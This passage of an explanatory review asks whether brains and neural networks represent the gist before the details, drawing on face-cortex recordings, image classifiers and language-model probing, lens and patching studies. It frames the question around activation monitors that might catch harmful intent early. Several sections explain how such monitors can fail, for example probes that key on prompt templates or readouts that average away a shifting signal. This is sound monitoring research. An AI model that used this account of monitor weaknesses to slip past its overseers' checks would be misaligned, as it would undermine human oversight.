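With few cells, the early reconstructions were best, but with more cells, the late and combined reconstructions overtook them. The researchers reproduced this crossover in a simulation where early cells had overlapping sensitivity to five features and late cells had varied sensitivity to sixty. Early cells mostly measured the same few features, on which faces differ a lot, so a handful of cells was informative but adding more helped little. When the researchers made artificial faces that did not vary in the leading features, later activity still separated individuals better, so the new tuning accounted for at least part of the improvement.

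The early activity therefore already carried some information about individual faces, although detection was strongest at first and fine discrimination improved later.

Scientists disagree about what the switch means. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), the psychologist Johannes Fahrenfort, who was not part of the team, says it could instead reflect a change in perceptual organization or conscious experience. The monkeys looked at the pictures without reporting what they saw, so the experiment cannot show when they recognized anything.

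Earlier work supports the reversal in some areas but not others. Issa, Cadieu and DiCarlo (2016), in *Evidence that the ventral stream codes the errors used in hierarchical inference*, compared responses to natural and distorted faces. Cells in the posterior part of the inferior temporal cortex quickly began responding more strongly to natural faces, then completely reversed that preference within 30 ms. Cells in the anterior part kept their preference for natural faces. Shi and colleagues, however, found reversals in their anterior patch as well. The two teams used different pictures and measures of selectivity, which may explain the different results.

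The cause of the switch is also unsettled. Spalek, Unnikrishnan and Di Lollo (2023), in *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*, argue that a first sweep of signals through the visual system can detect a generic face, but that recognizing an individual requires signals from other brain regions. Shi and colleagues favour connections within the patch, because ML switched before AM, so feedback from AM could not have caused ML's switch. That doesn't rule out feedback from other regions, and Tsao, the study's senior researcher, told The Transmitter that the team lacks "clinching evidence" for local circuits. In AlexNet, which has neither local loops nor feedback between layers, the face and object axes of face-selective units stayed correlated, as the researchers expected of units that each have a single axis.

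### Recordings from people

Recordings from human face-selective cortex show a similar order. *Dynamic encoding of face information in the human fusiform gyrus* (2014) used electrodes placed directly on the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other things. The paper reports that activity between 50 and 75 ms after an image appeared already showed whether the person was viewing a face.

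Quian Quiroga, Boscaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex*, recorded the activity of neurons in five epilepsy patients. The patients had electrodes in the midfusiform cortex so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. The recordings contained 78 signals, 33 from single neurons and 45 from small groups of neurons. The patients saw 60 pictures, 15 times each: famous faces, unfamiliar faces, famous places and unfamiliar places.

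| What the decoder had to tell | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Face or place | 91% | 50% |
| Familiar or unfamiliar face | 70% | 50% |
| Which of the 60 pictures | 22% | under 2% |

The researchers then gave the decoder 25 ms more of the response at a time and fitted an S-shaped curve to its accuracy on each question. The curve for face versus place rose first, and the curve for familiarity rose about 50 ms later. The curves for the individual pictures rose last and were still climbing at the end of the period.

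The sequence fits a coarse-to-fine account, but the questions were not equally hard. A few spikes may be enough to choose between two answers, while a choice among sixty keeps improving as more spikes come in. Comparing the midpoints of the curves removes the differences in final accuracy but not this difference in how many spikes each question needs. The patients also saw only one photograph of each person, so the decoder could have identified the photograph rather than the person.

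Comparisons among faces also support this order, and they do not depend on the large difference between a face and a building. *How face perception unfolds over time* (2019) found that information about a face's gender and age appeared in human brain recordings before information about its identity.

### When individual pictures come first

Other recordings show nearly the opposite order. In *Representational dynamics of object vision*, Carlson, Tovar and colleagues (2013) showed people images of 24 objects and recorded their brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They grouped the objects at four levels, from individual examples up to animate and inanimate things. Individual images were easiest to tell apart from the recordings about 120 ms after an image appeared, and animate and inanimate things at about 240 ms.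 In general, the more abstract the categories, the later they were easiest to tell apart.

Cichy, Pantazis and Oliva (2014), in *Resolving human object recognition in space and time*, found much the same with 16 people and 92 pictures. They trained classifiers to tell apart every pair of pictures at each millisecond. For each category, they then measured how much easier it was to separate pictures across the category boundary than pictures on the same side of it.

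| Distinction | Peak | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One picture or another | 102 ms | 98–107 ms |
| Natural or artificial | 122 ms | 107–254 ms |
| Human or animal face | 127 ms | 122–133 ms |
| Face or body | 136 ms | 131–140 ms |
| Animate or inanimate | 157 ms | 152–302 ms |
| Human or animal body | 170 ms | 104–252 ms |

Part of the conflict comes from what counts as a detail. A classifier can tell a photograph of a dog from one of a cat just because the dog's photograph is darker on the left. Moerel and colleagues (2025) warn that such low-level differences probably contribute to the early peak for individual images, so the peak may not show when the brain has formed a stable representation of the object. Separating identity from these differences requires several views of the same object. Freiwald and Tsao (2010) showed monkeys several views of each face and found that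 identity information that held across views built up gradually in AM, peaking at around 300 ms.

The recording site also matters. MEG picks up signals from much of the brain, and Cichy and colleagues matched the early part of the signal to the primary visual cortex, which handles edges and contrast, and the later part to the inferior temporal cortex. Sugase and Shi recorded only at this later stage. Quian Quiroga and colleagues also tested which photograph a person was seeing, but they recorded in face-selective cortex, where the specific photograph became readable last. The brain as a whole may therefore distinguish two photographs before it categorizes either, while a face-selective area signals that there is a face before it signals which face it is.

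Decoding also starts before it peaks, and the start matters more for an alarm, which needs only a readable gist. Carlson and colleagues could decode both the individual image and its category within about 100 ms, well before category decoding peaked. In the data from Cichy and colleagues, individual pictures became distinguishable from each other at 48 ms and faces became distinguishable from bodies at 56 ms, with overlapping confidence intervals.

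These points weaken the contrary result, but they are not evidence for gist-first processing. The evidence for gist-first processing is strong for faces in the brain regions that specialize in them, but it does not extend to every broad category. Faces share a layout that a simple detector can pick out, while animate things such as snakes, birds and people share much less. Harmful intent may be more like "animate" than "face", because two messages about a break-in can have few words in common. The face results are therefore a poor basis for assuming that a network will represent intent early.

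### Reading a code that changes

Shi and colleagues also tried the early decoder on late activity and the late decoder on early activity. Both completely failed to reconstruct faces, although each worked in its own window. A made-up cell shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature f is +1 for Anna's face and −1 for Beth's, and the cell fires at 20 + 5f spikes per second before the switch and 12 − 5f after it. The cell then fires more for Anna before the switch and more for Beth after it.

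| | Early rate | Late rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 25 | 7 | 16 |
| Beth | 15 | 17 | 16 |

A readout fitted to early activity would label a face "Anna" when firing is above 20 spikes per second and "Beth" when it is below. Applied to late activity, it would label both faces "Beth". Lowering the cut-off to 12 to allow for the weaker firing would make it get both faces wrong, because late activity still distinguishes the faces but Beth's now evokes the stronger firing. The readout's AUROC would therefore fall to 0, not to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

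The last column shows a different problem, in which the two faces produce identical rates when averaged over both periods, so a readout of the average could not tell them apart. Shi and colleagues suspect that a milder form of this effect scattered the face axes when they averaged over the whole response. A probe that averages a language model's activations over many tokens could miss a signal in the same way if the model changed how it represented the signal partway through.

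Their transfer failed on the features of individual faces. They did not report the same test for a decoder that only distinguishes faces from objects, so the result does not prove that an early readout of the gist would fail. It does show that a decoder that works well at one moment may work poorly at another. The combined decoder suggests a remedy, which is to use separate weights for early and late activity. A cell could then count in favour of a feature in one window and against it in the other, and the decoder's reconstructions were about as good as the late ones.

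Some codes change less completely. Cichy and colleagues trained classifiers at each time point and tested them at all the others. Accuracy generally fell sharply as the gap between training and testing times grew, but classifiers transferred well between about 100 ms and much of the period from 200 to 1,000 ms. Activity between roughly 250 and 500 ms was also similar enough for classifiers to work across neighbouring times. Someone building a monitor could run the same tests across layers or token positions to find where one probe is enough and where it needs replacing.

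## Testing the order as a network takes in its input

To test whether a network settles the gist first, a researcher can fit two probes at each layer, one for the kind of thing in the input (such as "dog") and one for the specific thing (such as "terrier"), and see which becomes accurate at an earlier layer. The probe for the kind usually will, even if the network treats kinds and specifics alike, because a correct answer of "terrier" also implies the correct answer "dog".

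### Why the broad label looks ahead

Take 20 classes in four groups of five: dog breeds, birds, vehicles and tools. Suppose that at some layer a probe names the right class for 60% of inputs. Each of those answers also gives the right group. The other 40% are errors, but some of them land in the right group by luck. If the errors are random, 4 of the 19 wrong classes lie in the correct group, so the group accuracy is

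$$0.60 + 0.40 \times \tfrac{4}{19} \approx 0.68$$

Real errors are rarely random, because a terrier looks more like a spaniel than like a hammer. If four in five errors fall within the correct group, group accuracy rises to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.92.

A graph that shows 92% for the group and 60% for the class is weaker evidence that the gist comes first than it looks. Of the 32-point gap, 8 points come from nesting alone and would appear for any grouping of the classes, however senseless. The other 24 points appear because the network represents similar classes in similar ways.

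In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) measured the effect of nesting on real image classifiers. They trained one of these, ResNet-50, to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They then merged the classes into three groups: 522 classes of artifacts, 398 of animals and 80 of other things. The network named the right class 79% of the time and the right group 97.7% of the time. When they instead shuffled the classes into three random groups of the same sizes, so that one group might contain both terriers and trucks, the network named the right group 87.6% of the time. Nesting therefore accounts for almost half of the gap between 79% and 97.7%.

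They also derived a formula for the accuracy to expect on random groups:

$$P_{\text{group}} = P_{\text{class}} + (1 - P_{\text{class}})\sum_r p_r^2$$

Here p_r is the share of examples in group r. For ResNet-50 the formula gives 88.2%, close to the measured value. For the 20 classes above it gives 70% instead of 68%, because it counts the correct class among the possible wrong answers. This simplification hardly matters with 1,000 classes.

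### Correcting for nesting and chance

Guessing also favours the broad label. With 20 equally common classes in four equal groups, a guess is right 5% of the time about the class and 25% of the time about the group. Malashin and colleagues handle this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over guessing a classifier has achieved. They applied the measure to successive stages of training, but it works equally well for layers:

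$$G(\ell) = \frac{A(\ell) - B}{A_{\text{best}} - B}$$

A(ℓ) is the accuracy at layer ℓ, B is the accuracy of guessing and A_best is the accuracy at the best layer.

Suppose the probe in the example reaches 90% class accuracy at its best layer, and its errors are random at every layer. Group accuracy then rises from 68.4% at the earlier layer to 92.1% at the best one. At the earlier layer, the class label has made (0.60 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 65%, of its possible gain, and the group label has made (0.684 − 0.25)/(0.921 − 0.25), also 65%. The broad label is no longer ahead, as it should be when errors are random. If four in five errors instead stay within the group at both layers, group accuracy rises from 92% to 98%. The group label has then made 92% of its gain by the earlier layer, compared with 65% for the class label, so the broad label really is ahead.

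A lead that remains after this correction may exist only because the groups are easier to tell apart, so the two tests still need to be equally difficult, as in the experiments on people. Testing the specific label only within a group, such as among dog breeds, also removes the nesting, because knowing that the picture shows a dog then doesn't help the probe. Guessing the label within a group is right 20% of the time, close to the 25% for guessing the group.

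### Text starts with the details

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, none of which identifies a terrier on its own, whereas a language model receives the word "terrier" itself. The numbers that enter the first layer are fixed for each token, so a probe could identify the token from them almost perfectly. They also carry some information about the word's category, because training tends to give related words similar numbers. But the model has to work out anything that depends on context, such as whether "bank" means a financial institution or the side of a river, or whether someone who wants to get into an office is a burglar.

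A model receives the words of a message as its input, so by construction it has these details before the gist. The open question is how many layers it needs to build the gist from them.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, then proposed a rough sequence of processing stages. In their account, early layers join tokens into words and names, so that a first name and a surname are treated as one person. Layers from there to about the middle build increasingly abstract features, moving from grammar to meaning. The second half of the network turns those features into a prediction of the next word, and the last layers sharpen that prediction.

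Several observations support this. Attention in the early layers goes disproportionately to the five preceding tokens, where the rest of a word or name would be. Other studies found that in the feature-building layers, probes improved rapidly while the logit lens showed almost no progress towards the next word. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarizes work by Emily Cheng and colleagues, who found that in the middle layers, surface features become harder to recover as grammar and meaning become easier.

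Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can run at once and that particular kinds of token may go through them differently. They also found that removing the first layer was catastrophic, but swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle did little harm, and less than deleting one. They take this as evidence that some of the operations can run in either order. If so, finding that the gist becomes readable one layer before some detail is weak evidence that the two must come in that order.

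### Finer concepts before broader ones

The most direct test of category breadth in language models is evidence against a gist-first order. Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, used activation patching to locate narrow and broad concepts in six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They drew nouns for animals, food and trees from WordNet, a database that organizes words by meaning, and had the language model Grok-3 arrange them into hierarchies such as food, dish and salad. The resulting dataset has 892 prompts and 241 concepts. One person checked it and corrected fewer than 4% of the answers.

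Each test used two sentences. The source sentence described a noun and ended with it, as in "A round bread with a hole is called Bagel". The target sentence asked about a property of a different noun, as in "The color of a cherry is". The researchers copied the activations for "bagel" at one layer and pasted them over those for "cherry" at the same layer. If the model's score for "brown" went up, that layer's activations carried something about bagels that the model could use. The effect at layer ℓ is

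$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = z_a(\text{patched at } \ell) - z_a(\text{unpatched})$$

where z_a is the model's raw score for the answer, here "brown".

To summarize each noun by a single depth, they took the five layers with the largest effects and calculated a weighted average of the layer numbers, which they call the layer centre of gravity:

$$\text{CoG} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\ell_i \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\Delta^{(\ell_i)}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{\Delta^{(\ell_j)}}}$$

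The exponentials give the largest effects most of the weight. For example, if the effects were 2, 3, 3, 2 and 1 at layers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 12, the centre would be at layer 5.8, while a plain average of the layer numbers would be 6.8. A concept's centre is the mean over the nouns grouped under it.

They then compared each broad concept with the concepts directly below it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the narrower concept had the earlier centre. If neither tended to come first, the percentage would be about 50%.

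| Model | Animals | Food | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 71% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 67% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 73% | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58% | 78% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 50% | 63% | 69% |

Twelve of the 18 results fall between 61% and 78%. The narrow-first tendency was significant in 16 of the 18 combinations on a test that accounts for the size of the differences, and in 14 on a simpler test that counts only their direction. The clearest exception is trees in Llama-2-7B, where the broader concept came first in 78% of pairs. The researchers suggest that the tree hierarchy is an outlier because it is flatter than the other two, but Gemma-2-9B had its strongest narrow-first result on the same trees. Qwen showed no tendency on animals, and Mistral's results for animals and trees were significant on only one of the two tests.

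When the researchers patched individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention step) instead of whole layers, the pattern mostly disappeared. Narrower concepts came first by a statistically significant margin in only 6 of the 18 combinations. The researchers infer that concepts are spread over many heads, but acknowledge that patching one head at a time may be too weak to reveal a concept that several heads share.

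The significance tests probably overstate the evidence. They treat every pair as independent, but each broad concept appears in about seven pairs. The tree results rest on 45 pairs drawn from only six broad concepts. If one of those concepts had an unusually late centre, all of its pairs would count in favour of narrow-first. That could also help explain why the same trees gave 22% in one model and 89% in another.

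### Different words, or one word's kind and identity?

For a message about a terrier, an overseer would want to know whether "dog" becomes readable before "terrier" does. Almeida and colleagues did not test this, because they never measured the same word's kind and identity separately. They compared nouns under a narrow concept with other nouns under a broad one, and each noun had its own source sentence, target sentence and answer. The answers were also properties such as colour, and a model could know that something is brown without having represented it as bread, let alone as a bagel.

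Differences between the words could therefore produce the result. Common words may reach a usable form at different layers from rare ones, and the researchers tested this with word counts from a collection of English texts. They left out the trees, most of which did not occur in the texts, and found a significant association with frequency in 6 of the remaining 12 combinations. The source sentences could also produce the result. One of them is "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric", and the expected answer is "yellow". The activations at "turmeric" could carry the colour from earlier in the sentence, in which case the patch would show how quickly the model copies an adjective.

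The centre of gravity is also a poor measure of when a concept first becomes available. Pasting in activations at the start of the network amounts to replacing the word, so it can change the answer before any layer has processed the word. The patch stops having an effect at the depth where information from the noun has already moved to later tokens. The centre falls between those points, so if two concepts become usable at the same layer, the one that stays usable for longer will have a later centre.

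A better test would use the same word for both questions. The researcher could paste "terrier" into a sentence about a sparrow and ask what kind of animal it is, then paste it into a sentence about a spaniel and ask a question whose answer differs between the two breeds. The source could be a description instead of the word, such as "the small breed that farmers used for hunting rats", so that the answer isn't already available at the first layer. The model would then have to work out both the kind of animal and the breed, as an image classifier does. A probe could replace the patching if it was tested on animals missing from its training examples. Otherwise it could learn which words go with "dog" without detecting anything that dogs have in common.

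Other work on language models has found broad and narrow meaning at about the same depth. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trained probes to recognize pairs of words in which one names a kind of the other, such as terrier and dog, as well as synonyms and opposites. Accuracy was spread broadly around the middle of each network, and the relations did not peak in any consistent order. The best layer was only 2 to 7 percentage points better than the average layer, so there was little sign of a distinct stage.

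In *Meaning Contracts*, Godoy Ortiz (2026) compared four models' activations for 1,200 sentences in five languages. Sentences expressing the same property, such as "hot", were closest together, those about neighbouring properties, such as "hot" and "cold", were further apart, and those on unrelated subjects were furthest apart. This ordering held over a band of layers in every model, and it means that both the broad subject and the exact property shape the activations. The study did not test which of the two appears first. It does show that a researcher could miss either one, because the ordering emerged only after Godoy Ortiz removed a few dominant patterns, which mostly reflected things like the language of the sentence.

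### Evidence for an early gist

Some studies find broad information very early in language models, though none compares it with equally difficult details. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens (2026) trained 128 probes on four models to recognize which of 16 kinds of task a prompt contained. Some kinds, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became readable earlier than others. But all 16 are gists, so the experiment compares one general kind of request with another and doesn't show when the specifics of a navigation problem become readable.

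The order among the 16 kinds of task is also fragile. Bouwens had only 215 prompts, about 13 for each kind, and tested how much the ranking depended on the way the activations were scaled before probing. The ranking under the standard scaling had a correlation of 0.287 with the ranking from unscaled activations and 0.101 with the ranking from another common method, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Bouwens therefore reports only whether a kind of task is readable early, in the middle or late. Anyone who claims that one label appears a few layers before another should repeat the analysis with different scaling.

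Older work suggests that a question's subject can be apparent within a model's first few layers. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) examined how activations at the last token cluster when models are given multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. It scored the match between clusters and subjects from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect). When five solved examples preceded the question, the score peaked at 0.82 in Llama-3-8B, around the third or fourth of its 32 layers. In Llama-3-70B, it reached 0.72 at about layer 7 of 80. Clusters that matched the answer (A, B, C or D) appeared only in the second half of the network, most clearly in models with extra training on such questions.

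This fits the idea of an early gist, but the solved examples may explain much of the match. They came from a pool with only five per subject, so every anatomy question followed the same five anatomy examples, and the prompts shared most of their text. A model could group the prompts by that text without recognizing anatomy. Without examples, the match never rose above 0.27. The researchers' explanation is that relevant context helps a model identify the subject sooner, which may also be true. One could separate the two explanations by giving each anatomy question different anatomy examples.

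*Density Field State Space Models* (Shinde, 2026) found an even larger gap between when the kind of question and the answer become readable. The model was a heavily compressed version of Mamba-2, which replaces attention with a fixed-size memory that it updates as it reads. At layer 3 of 48, a simple classifier could tell what type of fact a prompt asked for, such as a capital city or a chemical symbol, with 94% accuracy. The logit lens gave fragments such as "dust" and "undle" at that layer, and words like "located" and "author" by layer 33. Since the classifier worked where the lens output was unreadable, unreadable output isn't evidence that the gist is missing.

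To locate the facts, Shinde ran the model on prompts about two countries' capitals and swapped the activations at the last token. For all 45 pairs of countries, the swap reversed which capital the model favoured, but only between layers 32 and 36. The model appeared to classify the question almost 30 layers before it retrieved the answer.

But the early classification followed the wording. Question types that always used the same template, such as those about continents and currencies, formed tight clusters at layer 2. Questions about physics and medicine, which varied in wording, showed almost no separation at that layer and didn't cluster well at any other. Shinde concludes that the model first sorts prompts by their form. The study covers only one model, which rarely ranked the correct capital first, so its factual knowledge was weak.

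A probe for harmful intent could fail in the same way if most of the break-in requests in its training set start with "How do I get into" and most of the harmless ones don't. Testing the probe on templates held out of training would expose this, as would testing it on harmless requests with the same opening.

In these studies, the details that come after the gist are ones the model has to produce, either an exam answer or a capital city. Details in the prompt are available from the start, so "France" was available at the first layer, before "Paris" was. The same distinction applies to the break-in. If the user names the bank on the corner, a monitor cannot read the intent before the building, because the building is in the text. If the user asks which nearby office would be easiest to enter, the model has yet to choose one, and a monitor reading the intent at layer 5 could do so well before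 the model chooses.

### Image classifiers

Image classification gives a fairer test, since the network has to work out both the general kind and the specifics. In an influential early study, *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) concluded that the kind comes first. They fitted linear probes to individual layers of an image network and reported that early layers could separate high-level groups almost as well as the output layer could, while telling similar classes apart required deeper layers.

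They scored the groups by checking whether the predicted class and the true class belonged to the same group. Nesting classes within groups this way inflates the scores, because a wrong class can still fall in the right group. In the networks they examined, over 98% of errors confused classes within the same large block, either natural objects or artifacts. With two blocks of similar size, random guesses would pick the right block about half the time. A comparison with random groups would have shown how much of the early layers' success came from nesting. But the main finding is that early layers and the output score nearly the same on the same groups, and nesting alone would not produce that match.

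Malashin and colleagues looked for the same effect in ResNet-50 and did not find it. Probes on later layers did better on both the 1,000 classes and the three broad groups. No middle layer in any experiment recognized the groups about as well as the top layer did. That agrees with *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced the linear probe and found that classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. The 2017 study used AlexNet, a much shallower network, and different groups, so the results may not conflict as much as they seem to. A middle layer could also fall short of the top layer on broad groups and still have gained proportionally more on them than on specific classes, which might be enough for an alarm.

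Malashin and colleagues did find a strong broad-first order during training. ResNet-50 reached 95% of its final accuracy on the three real groups after 6 passes through the training data, but needed 64 passes for random groups of the same sizes. The network learned to tell animals from artifacts long before it learned to tell terriers from spaniels. An overseer can't use this order, however, because training ends before the finished network receives any pictures, and its layers need not compute two distinctions in the order the network learned them.

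Narrow features can even appear before broad ones. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature they measured coverage, the share of a broad group's classes that activate it. For example, a feature that responded to seven bird species covered 12% of ImageNet's bird classes. At layer 24 of 40, most features responded either to a single class or to a jumble of unrelated ones. By layer 36, there were 90 features that responded to every class in a broad group, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments, and to nothing else. Olson and colleagues write in their discussion that early layers align better with the hierarchy, but their results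 show the reverse.

This doesn't prove that DINOv2 recognizes an orca before it recognizes a whale. A linear probe could add up the features for individual kinds of whale and detect the group before any single feature represented it. The researchers also looked only at the class token, a position where the model collects a summary of the picture. They found no class information there in the early layers, but the positions that represent parts of the picture may have held some. A monitor that reads only a summary position can miss information that the network has not yet moved there.

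The choice of readout causes a similar problem in *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025). The paper applied the final classifier of several image models directly to earlier layers, much as the logit lens does for text. In models trained on labelled pictures, the early layers gave nearly equal probability to every class. As with unreadable lens output, the early layers may lack the information, or they may hold it in a format that the final classifier can't read. A probe trained for each layer would help to distinguish these explanations.

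The researchers wanted to detect pictures unlike those a model was built to classify. The last layer was usually the best single layer for this, but combining it with selected earlier layers worked better. For one version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, the false positive rate fell from 46% to 29% with the detector set to catch 95% of one of the two kinds of picture. Every combination included the last layer, so detection became more accurate but happened no earlier.

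### Colour is not a category

Studies of what individual neurons respond to can also give a false impression of a gist-first order. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic method to label neurons in four 12-layer image transformers. Colours were the most common labels in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, plants and animals dominated the late ones. The number of different labels per layer started under 100 and roughly doubled. In one model, 19 neurons in the first layer were labelled "green".

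The progression in the paper runs from simple features to complex ones. The paper calls the early concepts "more universal" and the later ones "more specialized", but green is universal only in the sense that many kinds of things can be green. Detecting a green patch does not place the picture in any broad category, since the patch could belong to a frog, a truck or a lawn. To show a gist-first order, the neurons would have to respond to animals in general at one layer and to particular animals later. The study's groupings could not reveal that because they mixed broad and narrow concepts. The group for objects and machines contained both "furniture" and "violin", and the one for natural things contained both "plant" and "mushroom".

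In CLIP, a scene's gist seems to come last. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) examined six of the 24 layers in a large version of the model and found colours and simple textures in the early layers, objects in the middle ones, and scenes and events in the deepest. Given a photograph of a break-in, the network would probably represent the person, the door and the crowbar before it represented the break-in.

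## Testing the order as a language model chooses its next word

When a user asks which nearby office would be easiest to enter, the model has to choose a building and write its answer one token at a time. Researchers can follow the prediction of a single token through the network's layers to see what the network determines before it settles on that token.

Gupta and colleagues published one such trace. They asked Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model, whether a sentence was positive or negative in sentiment and used the tuned lens to read the top two candidates at each layer. The leading candidate was "neighborhood" at layer 6 and a line break from layer 7 to layer 14. "Neutral" appeared in second place at layer 18, and "positive" took the lead at about layer 19. "Neutral" was not a permitted answer, but it does describe sentiment, so in this case the kind of answer seems to have appeared just before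 the answer itself. The candidates from earlier layers were unrelated to sentiment.

### Early guesses follow word frequency

Gupta and colleagues tested which tokens models usually favor in early layers by cutting Wikipedia passages off at random points and having four models predict the next token. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of these common-token guesses and nearly all early guesses from outside the thousand most common tokens.

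The researchers argue that early guesses are common words because early layers have had little chance to combine information from different parts of the text, and a common word is the best bet without context. The guesses probably use a little context, though. "The" makes up only 4 or 5% of ordinary text, so always guessing "the" would rarely be right, yet about 20% of the common-word guesses survive. The preceding word or two could account for this, since "the" is a good guess after "in front of". *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that, in two models with 32 billion parameters, a learned lens at layer 1 ranked the final token first about 20% of the time, out of roughly 100,000 possible tokens.

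The lens itself could produce this pattern. A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so if a layer holds little useful information, the lens does best by favouring common words. With the plain logit lens, rare tokens dominate the early layers instead, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to that lens failing to decode those layers. To check the tuned lens for bias, they retrained it with the influence of "the" cut to a thousandth. "The" was still the second most frequent guess in the early layers, so the preference for common words probably does come from the activations.

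Even so, a guess based on word frequency is not a gist, because a gist has to separate one kind of request from another. "The" is general only in the sense that it fits almost any text. If the first layer favours "the" after both a message about a break-in and a message about a cake, that guess can't help a monitor distinguish them. A researcher can remove much of the effect of word frequency by comparing the lens's ranking for a given text with its average ranking over many texts, because only the difference can reflect the topic.

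Words that carry a topic tend to emerge in later layers. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, words such as "the" and "a" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did not reach it until nearly layer 20. Gupta and colleagues also looked at facts that take several tokens to state, such as "New York City". In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a correct three-token answer emerged at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Once the model has written "New", the rest is easier to predict. Much of the computation that selects a specific answer therefore seems to happen late in the pass that produces its first token.

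A correct guess can also take more layers to become stable. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, used the logit lens on questions about sets of documents. The correct token typically became the top guess in the middle or later layers. It then took more layers to stay on top when the relevant document was in the middle of a long prompt than when it was at either end.

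### The permitted answers gather before the choice

Multiple-choice questions let researchers separate the form of an answer (a letter from A to D) from its content (which letter). Gupta and colleagues gave models multiple-choice exam questions and three other tasks with fixed answers, such as "positive" and "negative". Each prompt began with four solved examples. In the first half of the network, the permitted answers rose together into the top ranks. The models chose among them in the second half.

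An answer that leads in the middle layers may be only a default. On exam questions, Pythia-6.9B's top candidate kept changing, with some bias towards A. On the sentiment task, "positive" was ahead on average until the last layer, regardless of the eventual answer. A monitor reading the leading answer at a middle layer would often have reflected this bias.

All of this evidence comes from a lens, which can show that an answer is readable but not that the model uses it. According to *PatchLens*, information that the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. Gupta and colleagues therefore ran a patching experiment. They copied the activations from the position where the model was about to answer a sentiment question and pasted them into the same layer when the model was about to answer an exam question.

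The model still answered with a letter when they pasted at an early layer, because the remaining layers could still determine from the exam prompt what kind of answer it required. When they pasted at a later layer, the model answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative". The switch happened close to the layer where the tuned lens first showed only permitted answers in the top ranks.

This is stronger evidence than the lens because it depends on what the model outputs after the change rather than on a separate tool's translation of its activations. It also provides a check on the lens, and the two methods agreed in three of the four models. In Llama-3-8B, the tuned lens gave too late a point for when the model settled the form of its answer, partly because words such as "neutral" took up places among the top candidates.

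The experiment has two limitations. First, the solved examples in the prompt showed the permitted answers, so the model could have copied the form from them. In an ordinary conversation, it might settle the form later. Second, the patch replaced everything at the answer position, so a late patch may have transferred the choice of "positive" along with the instruction to give a sentiment. The experiment therefore cannot show which came first.

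### The hard decision layer

In some models, the choice of letter is surprisingly abrupt. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, tested four models on 100 questions from each of four datasets, with four options per question. At each layer, they used the logit lens to rank the letters A to D. They then looked for the layer that did most to raise the letter the model would eventually choose:

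$$\ell_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\left[\bar{R}_{\ell-1} - \bar{R}_{\ell}\right]$$

R̄ is the average rank of that letter, where 1 is the top and random ordering would give 2.5. For Qwen on a set of science questions, R̄ went from 2.31 at layer 24 to 1.04 at layer 25.

The table shows the results for CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday situations. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy from that layer on | Accuracy at the last layer |
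|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8 billion | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen | 4 billion | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite | 2 billion | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

Some layer must produce the largest change in rank even if the change is gradual, so finding such a layer proves little by itself. The size of the jump and its consistent position are better evidence. Qwen's jump was at layer 25 on all four datasets, and it stayed there after the researchers trained the model further on similar questions or changed the number of options. The term "hard decision layer" fits the other models less well. Llama gained another 17 percentage points on CommonsenseQA beyond the average for its later layers, and its hard decision layer moved from 18 to 23 on a set of graduate-level questions. Mistral was already well above chance before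 its jump.

The position ranges from 56% of the way through Llama to 80% of the way through Granite, so a monitor built for one model could not simply use the same layer in another. The researchers note that the larger models reached it earlier. But they tested only four models, each from a different developer, so something other than size could explain the trend.

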